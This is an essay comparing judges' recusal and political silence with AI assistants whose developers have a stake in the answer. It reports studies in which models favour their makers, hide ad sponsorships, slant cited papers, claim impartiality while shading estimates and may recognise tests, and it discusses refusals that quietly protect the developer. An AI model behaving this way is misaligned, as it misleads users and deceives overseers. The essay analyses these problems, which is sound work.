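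The Supreme Court's 2023 code includes both the duty to sit and the rule of necessity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Code of Conduct* (2023) explains that this is for a practical reason. A lower-court judge who withdraws can be replaced, but the law does not allow anyone to stand in for a Justice. A party who wants the Court to reverse a decision still needs five votes when only eight Justices sit, so a recusal has the same effect as a vote against that party. An even split also leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no national precedent. The Supreme Court therefore reads some of its recusal rules narrowly. For example, a Justice with school-age nieces and nephews can hear a case about student loans.

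Geyh accepts the rule of necessity where every judge has the same conflict. He objects to the suggestion in the code's commentary that the rule might also be used to prevent tied votes. A tie is inconvenient, but the Court has settled ways of dealing with one. On the broader reading, a Justice whose impartiality was in serious doubt could cast the deciding vote in a five-to-four case, even though a lower-court judge under the same statute would have to withdraw. Geyh's argument is stronger. A party seeking reversal loses something when a Justice withdraws, but it has already had a decision from judges whose impartiality was not in question.

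In October 2026 the Supreme Court had too few Justices to decide *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, a dispute over the rights to a 1962 song. *Bonus 258* (Vladeck, 2026) quotes the Court's order. Four of the nine Justices took no part, and the Court needs six to act, so the lower court's ruling was automatically affirmed under a federal statute. The Court did not explain the recusals. According to *Supreme Court Can't Take up Copyright Case* (Hicks, 2026), all four Justices have book deals with Penguin Random House, which has the same parent company as BMG. A case against that parent company ended the same way in May 2025, after five recusals.

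The four did not rely on the rule of necessity, and strictly they didn't need to, because the statute provided a way to resolve the case without them. The result is still troubling. Vladeck argues that one company is now effectively exempt from Supreme Court review in a wide range of cases. Recusal works by replacing a conflicted judge with another, so it fails when the possible substitutes share the same interest, as all copies of an AI model do when the question concerns their maker.

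The proposed remedies either provide substitute Justices or remove conflicts of interest. *Four Recusals, No Quorum* (Rosenbaum, 2026) suggests term limits, under which Justices who had left the active bench could fill in for those who recuse themselves. Fix the Court, a watchdog group, proposes withholding Justices' book earnings until they retire, so that they could hear cases involving their publishers. Hicks replies that the Justices would still have a financial interest in a party, and asks whether they should take private book deals at all.

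### Judges of their own recusal

The law forbids people to judge their own cause, yet it usually lets a judge decide whether she is biased. It does so for practical reasons, since she knows the facts best and a separate hearing for every complaint would encourage more complaints. But she has to make that decision with the same judgment that is in doubt. Benjamin, for example, wrote four opinions explaining that he had looked for bias in himself and found none.

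Most judges' refusals to recuse can at least be appealed, but Supreme Court Justices "largely police themselves", as Johnson (2026) put it in *Supreme Court recusals stop music case in its tracks, strike warning note*. When Scalia was asked to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had just been duck hunting, the Court referred the request to him alone. His 2004 memorandum explaining his refusal is the source of the line in the code's commentary about a recusal counting as a vote against one party.

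The Supreme Court (2026) made a modest change to its rules, effective March 16, 2026, that requires parties to list everyone involved in the lower-court case and give the stock ticker symbols of any companies that have them. New software compares these lists with a list from each Justice's chambers. Howe, in *Supreme Court updates recusals process*, describes the sort of slip the software might catch. In January, Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from an oil-company case less than a week before the argument. He owned stock in a company that had dropped out of the Supreme Court proceedings but was still a party in the lower court.

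Better record-keeping should help, because many conflicts are matters of record. Hicks cites Fix the Court's count that 27 of the Justices' 82 recusals in the last term involved stock. She also cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* finding that more than 100 federal judges had heard over 600 cases despite financial conflicts. But the software does not change who decides on recusal, and it can find only what a Justice's chambers put on the list. The same system in West Virginia would have missed the justice's holiday on the Riviera unless he had entered Blankenship's name himself.

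## AI systems whose makers have an interest in the answer

Suppose Rob sends Ines her share of the deposit through a payment app that the assistant's developer owns. The money arrives four days late, and Ines's bank charges her £25 for going overdrawn. Rob asks the assistant whether he, Ines or the app company should pay the £25. The assistant has a conflict of interest, and another copy of the model would have the same conflict if Rob started a new conversation.

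### What a reasonable observer would suspect

An informed observer would know that the developer chose the model's training data, the answers to reward and the standing instructions. She could therefore reasonably question the model's impartiality about the app, which is enough under the American test for apparent bias. She could also explain how the developer's interest might affect the answer, as the Australian test requires. The Canadian test would be harder to meet, because without measurements she could hardly know that an unfair answer was more likely than not.

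She would also distrust the assistant's opinion of a rival's app, since the assistant's developer gains when its competitors look bad. The developer's stake in questions about AI regulation varies more. It has an obvious stake in public opinion of a bill that would make developers pay for their models' mistakes, but it may have none in a rule about cameras at airports.

Advertising looks most like the old case of the village mayor who earned extra only when he convicted someone. OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT by the view or by the click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026). If praise for a product in an answer led more users to click the advertisement below it, OpenAI would earn more from praise, whether or not anyone had planned it.

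Developers also have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fight. In its governing document, Anthropic asks Claude to be "quite cautious" about reputational, legal and other harms to Anthropic that result from Claude's own actions. Finke and Casper, who quote the passage, see a tension between it and the document's call for even-handedness. Owners may also have political aims. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could slant a political answer towards a party that had paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners.

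### Measuring favour towards the developer

Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running their main experiment, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They showed 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. Some requests asked only for a summary, while others asked whether the author was fair or whether the user should boycott the company. Other models then graded each response from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, with higher grades for responses kinder to the company.

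Raw averages would mislead, because some models are gentler than others about everybody and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

grade = overall average + model + story + request + grader + θ × (½ if the story is about the model's own maker, −½ if not) + random error

The partiality score, θ, measures how much more favourably models respond about their own maker after the equation accounts for everything else. A score of 1 means entirely favourable responses about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about other companies, and −1 means the reverse. Suppose a company's models average 2.6 on stories about other companies and 3.2 on stories about their own, while everyone else's models treat the two sets alike. The gap is 0.6 out of a possible 4 points, so the score is 0.15.

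| Company | Partiality score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The evidence of favouritism is very strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The effects are small, though. xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about a seventh. No usable model could score close to 1, because users would notice if it always praised its maker and condemned everyone else.

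Anthropic's models may have favoured the company partly by doubting stories about it. A keyword search suggested that they questioned whether a story was real in 22% of their responses about Anthropic, but in only 9% of those about other companies. The models had not seen some of the recent stories in training, but adjusting for this hardly changed the difference in scores. At each of the four companies, the newest and most capable models showed the least partiality. They may have been more impartial than older models, or better at recognising a test.

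It is unclear from the scores whether anyone intended the favouritism. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have wanted its models to play down its controversies, or might have caused this by accident, such as by training them on employees' flattering internal messages. A model might also have come to protect its maker's reputation as a way of protecting itself. The smaller scores seem most likely to be accidental, because a deliberate scheme would risk a scandal for little gain. Intent is more plausible at xAI, which has admitted that someone once instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

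### When the developer is mentioned in passing

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested questions in which the company's name should have made no difference, unlike questions about a company's scandal, where the user knows that the company is the subject. They looked for cases where a model's own values shifted its answer against the user's wishes, and checked whether the model disclosed this. They asked each question many times, changing only the company.

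In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble", a feared overvaluation of the industry, was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT model showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

In another test, Betley and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a model had taken the question to be partly about the named company's prospects, which would have made the name relevant. The user shared a tweet that criticised language models and tagged a company at the end, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-like general intelligence with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave less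 optimistic ones when it tagged Google.

The job-offer test shows how such a bias can work without false statements. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which is a reason to take the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured taking the offer slightly more when the offer came from Anthropic. GPT models showed no own-company bias here, and Gemini again leaned slightly the other way.

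GPT models did show some bias when they acted as graders. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random. On everyday requests, Anthropic's agent preferred answers labelled as an older Claude model's to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, only Anthropic's agent favoured its own company, choosing the answer labelled Claude in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%.

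The null result for GPT models may mean that they keep a preference for OpenAI out of their answers, or that they have no such preference. The tests also can't rank the companies fairly, because Betley and colleagues developed most of them on Claude models and kept tasks partly because Claude showed an effect. The null result for GPT doesn't contradict Finke and Casper's small positive score for OpenAI. Their requests were mainly about the company's conduct, and a model might well defend its maker against an accusation without favouring it in a question about the economy.

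Betley and colleagues think Claude's bias towards Anthropic is probably an unintended failure of training, since Anthropic's document rules out such favouritism. They point out that the same document also discusses the company's mission and calls Claude central to its commercial success. Claude may have learned to treat this as a reason to favour the company.

### Changing who the model thinks it is

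Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came closer to identifying a cause by changing how a model identified itself. They gave it a list of good and bad words and asked it to pair each word with one of two AI models. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o chose the pairing that favored GPT for 90% of the words when the alternative was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. When they repeated the test through the API, the preference disappeared, with figures of 51% and 53%.

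The likely reason is that the website's standing instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the programmers' interface does not. When Lehr and colleagues added one line saying so, the preference came back. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it made the pairing that flattered GPT less than 1% of the time. The bias extended to the companies. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google for 98% of words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 10% when told it was Gemini.

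The researchers also asked two models to rate job candidates, security software and a hospital chatbot, each linked to an AI model. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model rated the option linked to its assigned identity higher, often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

Lehr and colleagues think that models prefer a competitor when mislabelled as its product because they associate whatever they take to be themselves with good things. Deliberate loyalty training cannot easily explain this preference, since no company would train its model to behave this way. Their experiments used older models, however, and newer Gemini models do not seem to favour Google, so training can apparently weaken or outweigh this tendency.

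The identity effect also complicates Finke and Casper's null results, because they too used a programmers' interface. One of the three Google models they tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which identified itself as Claude when Lehr and colleagues queried it through such an interface. A model that can't correctly identify its maker has less opportunity to favor it. This cannot fully explain the null results, because GPT-4o identified itself just as unreliably and still slightly favored OpenAI.

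### Advertisers and the developer's own products

As of May 2026, the large companies said they kept advertisements apart from answers, according to official statements that Qiu and Mei collected. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot put advertisements below the response, and OpenAI said the advertisements did not influence the response. Google also placed some advertisements inside its AI summaries of search results in certain countries. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

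Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what might happen without that separation. They had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The user was choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Averaged across users and settings, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

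In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models suggested a sponsored alternative, and on average they concealed the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus had been fairly reluctant to recommend the more expensive flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

The researchers gave these models their reason to favor the airlines, so the experiment shows how readily the models would carry out a company's wishes if the company expressed them. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

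A developer can also gain when its model recommends the developer's own services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tests for this with 20 programming tasks that several companies' services could handle. Once a model had chosen one company's service, the choice carried over into later, logically separate files at rates of up to 90.3%. A small initial preference could therefore tie a customer to one supplier, though the study did not measure what that would cost. Some of the services differ in popularity and maturity, so a preference for one is not always a sign of bias.

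### Substitutes for recusal

If the assistant withdraws from Rob's question about the £25, another copy can't take over, because every copy has the same conflict of interest. The rule of necessity would not justify the assistant ruling anyway, because Rob can ask others, including Ines's bank and a consumer adviser. The obvious substitutes for recusal are disclosure, referral to another company's model, outside audits and refusal.

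Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to arrange. In Finke and Casper's experiment, two Claude models sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them and advised some scepticism. No other model did so. Disclosure suits arbitrators fairly well, because the parties can reject an arbitrator who discloses a connection. Users can also reject an AI assistant, but they are likely to do so only if they take the warning seriously.

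There is some evidence that disclosing an AI system's commercial interest does little to protect its users. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled each sponsored book, the figure was still 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and people might be warier about money or politics. But the labels were prominent, and most people still failed to identify which books the chatbot had favoured.

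A model that mentions its maker discloses an interest, but not necessarily a bias. Betley and colleagues found that Claude, when asked about the AI bubble, often noted in its reasoning that it had a conflict of interest but seldom acknowledged that this affected its estimate. In the job-offer test, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict in 54.6% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models mentioned one in under 1%. Even an attentive user could not tell from Fable's warning that it would have recommended different reading if the offer had come from another employer.

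A model's assurance that it has put the conflict aside is even less reliable. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, telling them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 said several times in its reasoning that its estimate was honest, while lowering it from 54 million to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold. It may have been unable to detect its own bias, as Justice Benjamin may have been in *Caperton*.

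Disclosing the interest still helps a little, because Rob then knows to look elsewhere, but he doesn't know how far to correct the answer or in which direction. Someone who assumed that Gemini favoured Google, and adjusted for it, would have made its forecasts about the AI bubble less accurate. A notice would be more useful if it gave the size and direction of the bias that outsiders had measured in that model on similar questions.

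Another option is to send Rob to a different company's model. That company has no reason to protect the app, but it would gain if the app looked bad, so it also has an interest in the answer. On questions about AI regulation, the companies may all share the same interest, as all federal judges did in the case about judges' pay. Rob also can't always tell whose model he is using. A business can put its own name on a model it rents, and Lehr and colleagues' results suggest that the model's preferences may shift to favor the new name.

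Asking two competitors' models works better than asking one, because each model's answer may include something the other's omits. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on political subjects use models from more than one company, or none at all. Rob could be fairly confident that the app caused the late payment if the developer's model and its competitor's both gave that answer. He would learn much less from two answers against a new tax on AI companies, because both companies have an interest in avoiding the tax.

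An outside auditor can compare enough answers to detect a bias that no single answer would reveal, but the auditor has to test the product people use. An auditor who tested GPT-4o only through the API would have missed the strong self-preference that Lehr and colleagues found on the website.

Auditors can probably use models to help with grading, as long as they hide the right information. Finke and Casper did not tell their grading models who had written each response, and found no sign that the graders favoured their own makers. The coding agents that could see the labels did favour their makers. Telling these agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias, while a vaguer request for fairness worked on Anthropic's agent but not on OpenAI's. Hiding names is harder when the question is about a company's reputation. An audit would also come too late for Rob, who needs an answer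 about the £25 today.

For an AI assistant, the closest thing to recusal is refusing to answer. In one of Finke and Casper's transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest". That was candid, but it also suited Anthropic. An assistant that discusses every company's scandals except its maker's gives its maker a protection that no competitor gets. OpenAI's rules list refusal to engage with controversial topics as one way of steering users. Like a Supreme Court Justice's recusal, an assistant's silence helps whoever benefits if nothing changes, which is the developer when a user is considering a boycott.

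A narrower refusal avoids part of this problem. The assistant could decline to decide who owes the £25, say that its developer owns the app, and help Rob find the app's terms, the payment's time stamps and the financial ombudsman's complaint form. The developer's interest might still influence which documents the assistant picked, as it did with the research papers. But Rob and Ines could read the documents themselves, and the ombudsman does not work for the developer.

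## Judges' silence on political questions and AI reticence

An assistant may also withhold its opinion when its developer has nothing to gain from the answer. Such reticence on questions like abortion resembles a judge's public silence, but only some of judges' reasons for keeping quiet apply to AI.

### What judges may not say

Under Canon 3A(6) of the Judicial Conference's code, a federal judge should not comment publicly on the merits of a case that is pending or impending in any court, even one where she will never sit. The restriction applies until the final appeal is over, and she should require the same restraint from her staff. She may still speak in the course of her official duties, explain how courts work, and give scholarly talks for legal education.

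Under Canon 5, a judge should stay out of party politics. She should not hold office in a political organisation, endorse or oppose a candidate, make political donations, or buy a ticket to a party's dinner. She should resign before running for office. She can still write and lecture on legal and other subjects, and advise legislators about the justice system, as long as this does not cast doubt on her impartiality.

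The ban on comment mainly guards against prejudgment. A judge who has told a newspaper that Rob is lying about the worktop will find it embarrassing to rule for him later, whatever the evidence shows. The ban also protects the parties, who cannot answer remarks made outside the courtroom and may settle for less if they think the result is fixed. The ban on politics is more about trust. A landlord who loses before a judge who campaigned for the tenants' party will suspect that this was the reason, and will have no way to check.

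### *United States v. Microsoft*

The best-known breach of these rules came in the U.S. government's case against Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard the case without a jury, ruled against the company, and in June 2000 ordered it to split in two. Newspapers and magazines then published private interviews he had given while the case was still before him. He had given them on condition that nothing appeared until he had finished. In the interviews, he compared Bill Gates to Napoleon and the company's executives to gangland killers who insist on their innocence, and explained the break-up order with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention.

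In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously disqualified Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson from the Microsoft antitrust case over his secret interviews with reporters. It found no evidence of actual bias, but held that an informed observer would question his impartiality. The secrecy made matters worse because it suggested that he knew the interviews were improper, and it prevented Microsoft from objecting while he could still be replaced. The court threw out his order to break up the company, for this and other reasons, but kept his findings of fact and upheld much of his ruling that Microsoft had broken the law. A new judge later approved a settlement that did not break up the company.

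Jackson was entitled to think badly of Microsoft after hearing months of evidence. He could have put much the same view of its executives' honesty in his written findings, where the company could have challenged it on appeal. The rule assumes that judges have opinions and governs where they express them.

### Candidates and nominees

Elections make this silence harder to keep, because voters want to know what candidates think. *White*, the 2002 case from which Scalia's three senses of impartiality come, began with Gregory Wersal, a candidate for Minnesota's supreme court who had criticised that court's decisions on crime, welfare and abortion. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the state's ban on candidates announcing their views violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Scalia pointed out that a candidate could publish the same views the day before he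 entered the race and repeat them after he won, so the rule did little to keep judges open-minded.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that judges do not represent voters as legislators do, so a state that elects them need not let them campaign in the same way. She also thought the rule was needed to support a separate ban, which the Court left in place, on promising to decide cases a certain way. Without the rule, candidates could present their promises as opinions. A tenant at a campaign meeting will take "I believe landlords should pay for wear and tear" as a promise, even though it is worded as an opinion. Justice Stevens, also dissenting, argued that seeking votes by taking positions on disputed issues undermines the public's belief that judges decide on the facts and the law.

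Nominees for appointed judgeships mostly decline to discuss the disputed issues that *White* allows candidates for elected judgeships to discuss. At her confirmation hearing in 1993, Ginsburg told senators that she could give "no forecasts, no hints" about how she would vote. A forecast would commit her before she had heard the arguments, and it could look like a promise made in exchange for confirmation. The drawback is that a nominee's answers can be accurate and still tell the public very little. In 2018 Brett Kavanaugh correctly told senators that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision protecting abortion, was settled as a precedent, and in 2022 he voted to overrule it.

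### Judges who spoke out in 2025 and 2026

Mark Wolf, a federal judge in Massachusetts appointed by President Reagan, gave up his lifetime post in November 2025. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that he could no longer bear the limits on what judges may say in public, and accused President Trump of using the law against his opponents while sparing his friends. Wolf followed the rule as intended, because he took a side only after he had stopped deciding cases.

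Other judges have shared their views anonymously. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that 47 of the 65 federal judges who answered its questions thought the Supreme Court was handling its emergency orders badly. Anonymity protected the judges from complaints but left litigants unable to tell which judges held which views.

A government can also use the rules to attack a judge. In July 2025 the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington. He had reportedly told Chief Justice Roberts and others, at a closed meeting of judges, that colleagues feared the administration would ignore court orders. Days later he was hearing a challenge to the administration's deportation flights, and the department said he had prejudged it. Jeffrey Sutton, the chief judge of another circuit, dismissed the complaint in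 an order that became public in early 2026. He found that the department had not substantiated its account and that the judges' concern was a normal enough topic for such a meeting.

### What developers ask of assistants

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to describe each side in terms that side would accept, and to present several views where there is no empirical or moral consensus. One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training concerns subjects such as abortion and gun control, and reads in part, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

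OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of political bias in a model: presenting political opinions as its own, covering an issue one-sidedly, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without a valid reason to discuss politics. Unjustified silence therefore counts as bias, just as voicing an opinion does. Both companies want something closer to a judge's lecture at a law school, which Canon 3A(6) permits, than to a judge's silence about a pending case.

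These rules do not bind every product built on the models. Anthropic lets businesses that reach Claude through the API configure it to reflect their own values, and OpenAI lets them override its objectivity default. The companies also write the rules under outside pressure. President Trump signed an executive order saying that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*), and Fortune (2025) describes companies adjusting to the administration's purchasing rules. Federal judges get their code from other judges, whereas a developer that wants government contracts has to consider what one political party thinks neutrality is.

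### The companies' own tests

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests for the Democratic and Republican cases on healthcare. A grading model checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

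The gaps among the top four models are too small to mean much. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because Claude ran with standing instructions to be even-handed while GPT-5 ran with none, and Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, but this is less of a concern because GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

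OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic five ways, from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. It scored answers from 0, for no bias, to 1. The worst score was 0.138, from the older model o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. Stating a personal opinion was one of the most common forms of bias.

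OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses to requests for recipes, cover letters and computer code, so the figure does not show how common bias is in responses to political questions.

### Independent tests

The models looked much worse in the *Washington Post* test that Schaul reported in June 2026. Reporters asked political questions and counted how often each model gave only the left-leaning argument, only the right-leaning one, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. Even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

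But the *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the same instructions and then removed them step by step. The last step also dropped questions on which one side's supposed position was unpopular with its own voters, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

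| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The replication still found some political lean in the models' answers. When two newer models regraded the answers for overall leaning, they rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's as at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left. An answer can mention both sides and still lean towards one through its order, evidence and last sentence.

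Results also depend on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's election. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, which differs from the middle of American politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the language of the question matters too. It checks whether models refuse or hedge more when asked to argue one side of an issue than the other. This measure is useful because an assistant that is reticent about only one side's arguments favors the other side.

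In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 through their APIs whom to vote for in 479 U.S. election races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate and not hedge. The Taiwanese journalist 林 reports in *AI也有政黨傾向* (2026) that when the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Out of 1,437 answers each, GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not simply following local opinion.

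OpenAI objected that few people use its models this way and that ChatGPT declines the question. The Grok app declined it too. But the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh used simple prompts to get both apps to answer, and that their choices largely matched his earlier results. Parikh suspects that the same leanings affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Convovo's figures do not show this, though the LessWrong regrading makes it plausible for GPT.

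### Where the comparison with judges fails

A judge stays silent about a case only until she rules, when she has to say what she thinks and why. An assistant that declines to say whether rent control is fair will decline again next year, and will never publish its view or its reasons. Its reticence is closer to the ban on judges taking part in party politics, which lasts for a judge's whole career. But a judge's rulings still build up a public record from which people can work out her general outlook, while an assistant's conversations are private and leave no such record.

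Canon 3A(6) also relies heavily on the word "pending." A case is pending from the day someone files it until the last appeal ends, and anyone can check the court's records. No comparable record shows which political questions are contested. Anthropic's test is whether an empirical or moral consensus exists, which requires a judgment about whose views count. A party could turn a fact into a "contested question" by contesting it loudly enough. In 2025, when Democratic senators asked several of Trump's judicial nominees who had won the 2020 election, the nominees would say only that Joe Biden had been certified as the winner. They treated the question as a political controversy, although Biden won and the courts had rejected the challenges to the result. An AI assistant that decided which topics were contested by how loudly people argued about them would make the same mistake and reach far more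 people.

Most of the reasons for a judge's silence do not apply to an AI assistant. The assistant will never rule on whether abortion should be legal, so it has nothing to prejudge and no parties to protect. The need to maintain trust does apply. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and coauthors in which users found a model's answers less biased, and better, when the researchers had told it to be neutral. That is a benefit, but users were judging how the answers looked, and a skilful answer can look neutral while favouring one side.

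### Candour and scale

The main argument for letting assistants say what they think is that if a model's leaning affects its answers anyway, the user is better off knowing about it, just as Microsoft would have been better off hearing Jackson's opinions while it could still object. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, says she would like companies to be clear about their current value systems so that people know what they are using. Reticence can also be a little condescending, because adults are used to hearing opinions they can reject. They expect more from a friend than "there are strong views on both sides" in answer to every hard question.

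The reply is that no friend talks to hundreds of millions of people. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or ordinary version of ChatGPT. Those who used a biased version tended to move towards its side, whichever party they belonged to. A columnist with that effect on readers competes with others who push the other way, but a popular assistant would push its users in every district the same way, which could decide a close election.

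Scale also counts against hidden leanings, because a slant that an assistant never mentions reaches just as many people. Reticence is therefore worth having only if someone also measures and reduces the leaning. An assistant's own statement of its views would not be a very reliable guide either. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to pick a candidate all three times in 441 of the 479 races. A model that almost always picks Republicans in one setting and almost always declines in another has no settled opinion to report.

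The developer should therefore do most of the disclosing. It can publish how its models lean politically across thousands of questions in several languages, and let outsiders repeat the tests. The assistant can keep its political opinions to itself in conversation and share those results with users who ask.

### Three questions about a rent cap

Suppose Ines moves to a city that has just capped rent increases for existing tenants, and a landlords' association has sued to overturn the cap. She asks her assistant whether rents there rose faster than wages over the past ten years, whether the cap is fair, and whether the landlords will win.

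Official figures settle the first question. If they show that rents rose faster, the assistant should say so plainly, even though the tenants' campaign prints the same figure on its leaflets. Adding a landlord's perspective for balance would suggest doubt where there is none.

Whether the cap is fair depends partly on how to weigh the interests of people who already have a flat against those of people still looking for one, and on how free owners should be to set their own prices, so reticence makes sense here. The assistant can give the best case for each side and report the evidence on how caps affect the supply of flats, even if that evidence favours one side. It can also help Ines apply her own values, for example by telling her that the cap is more attractive if she cares most about letting families stay near their schools. This is much more useful to her than declining to answer, and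 it leaves the choice of values to her.

A federal judge would have to stay silent on the merits of the lawsuit until the last appeal was over. The assistant has more freedom because it will not decide the case. It can explain the landlords' claims, point out the weak ones and roughly estimate their chances, as a lawyer or a journalist might. But if the court used the same model to help draft its ruling, the landlords would have good reason to ask what the model had already told Ines.

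## Hearing both sides

The landlords' worry about what a model had already told Ines is familiar in law. A party has a right to be heard before a court rules against it, and that right is worth little if the judge has already discussed the case privately with the other side.

### The right to be heard

In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), an English court applied this right to a builder. The law required Cooper to give the local board seven days' notice before starting a house, and allowed the board to demolish the house if he didn't. Cooper said he had sent the notice, but the board demolished his half-built house without asking him for an explanation. Although the statute did not mention a hearing, the court found that the board should have let him speak first and held it liable.

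Officials in such cases often argue that a hearing would have changed nothing. Robert Megarry, an English judge, answered in 1969 that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". Someone who has heard only one side can't easily judge what the other would have added.

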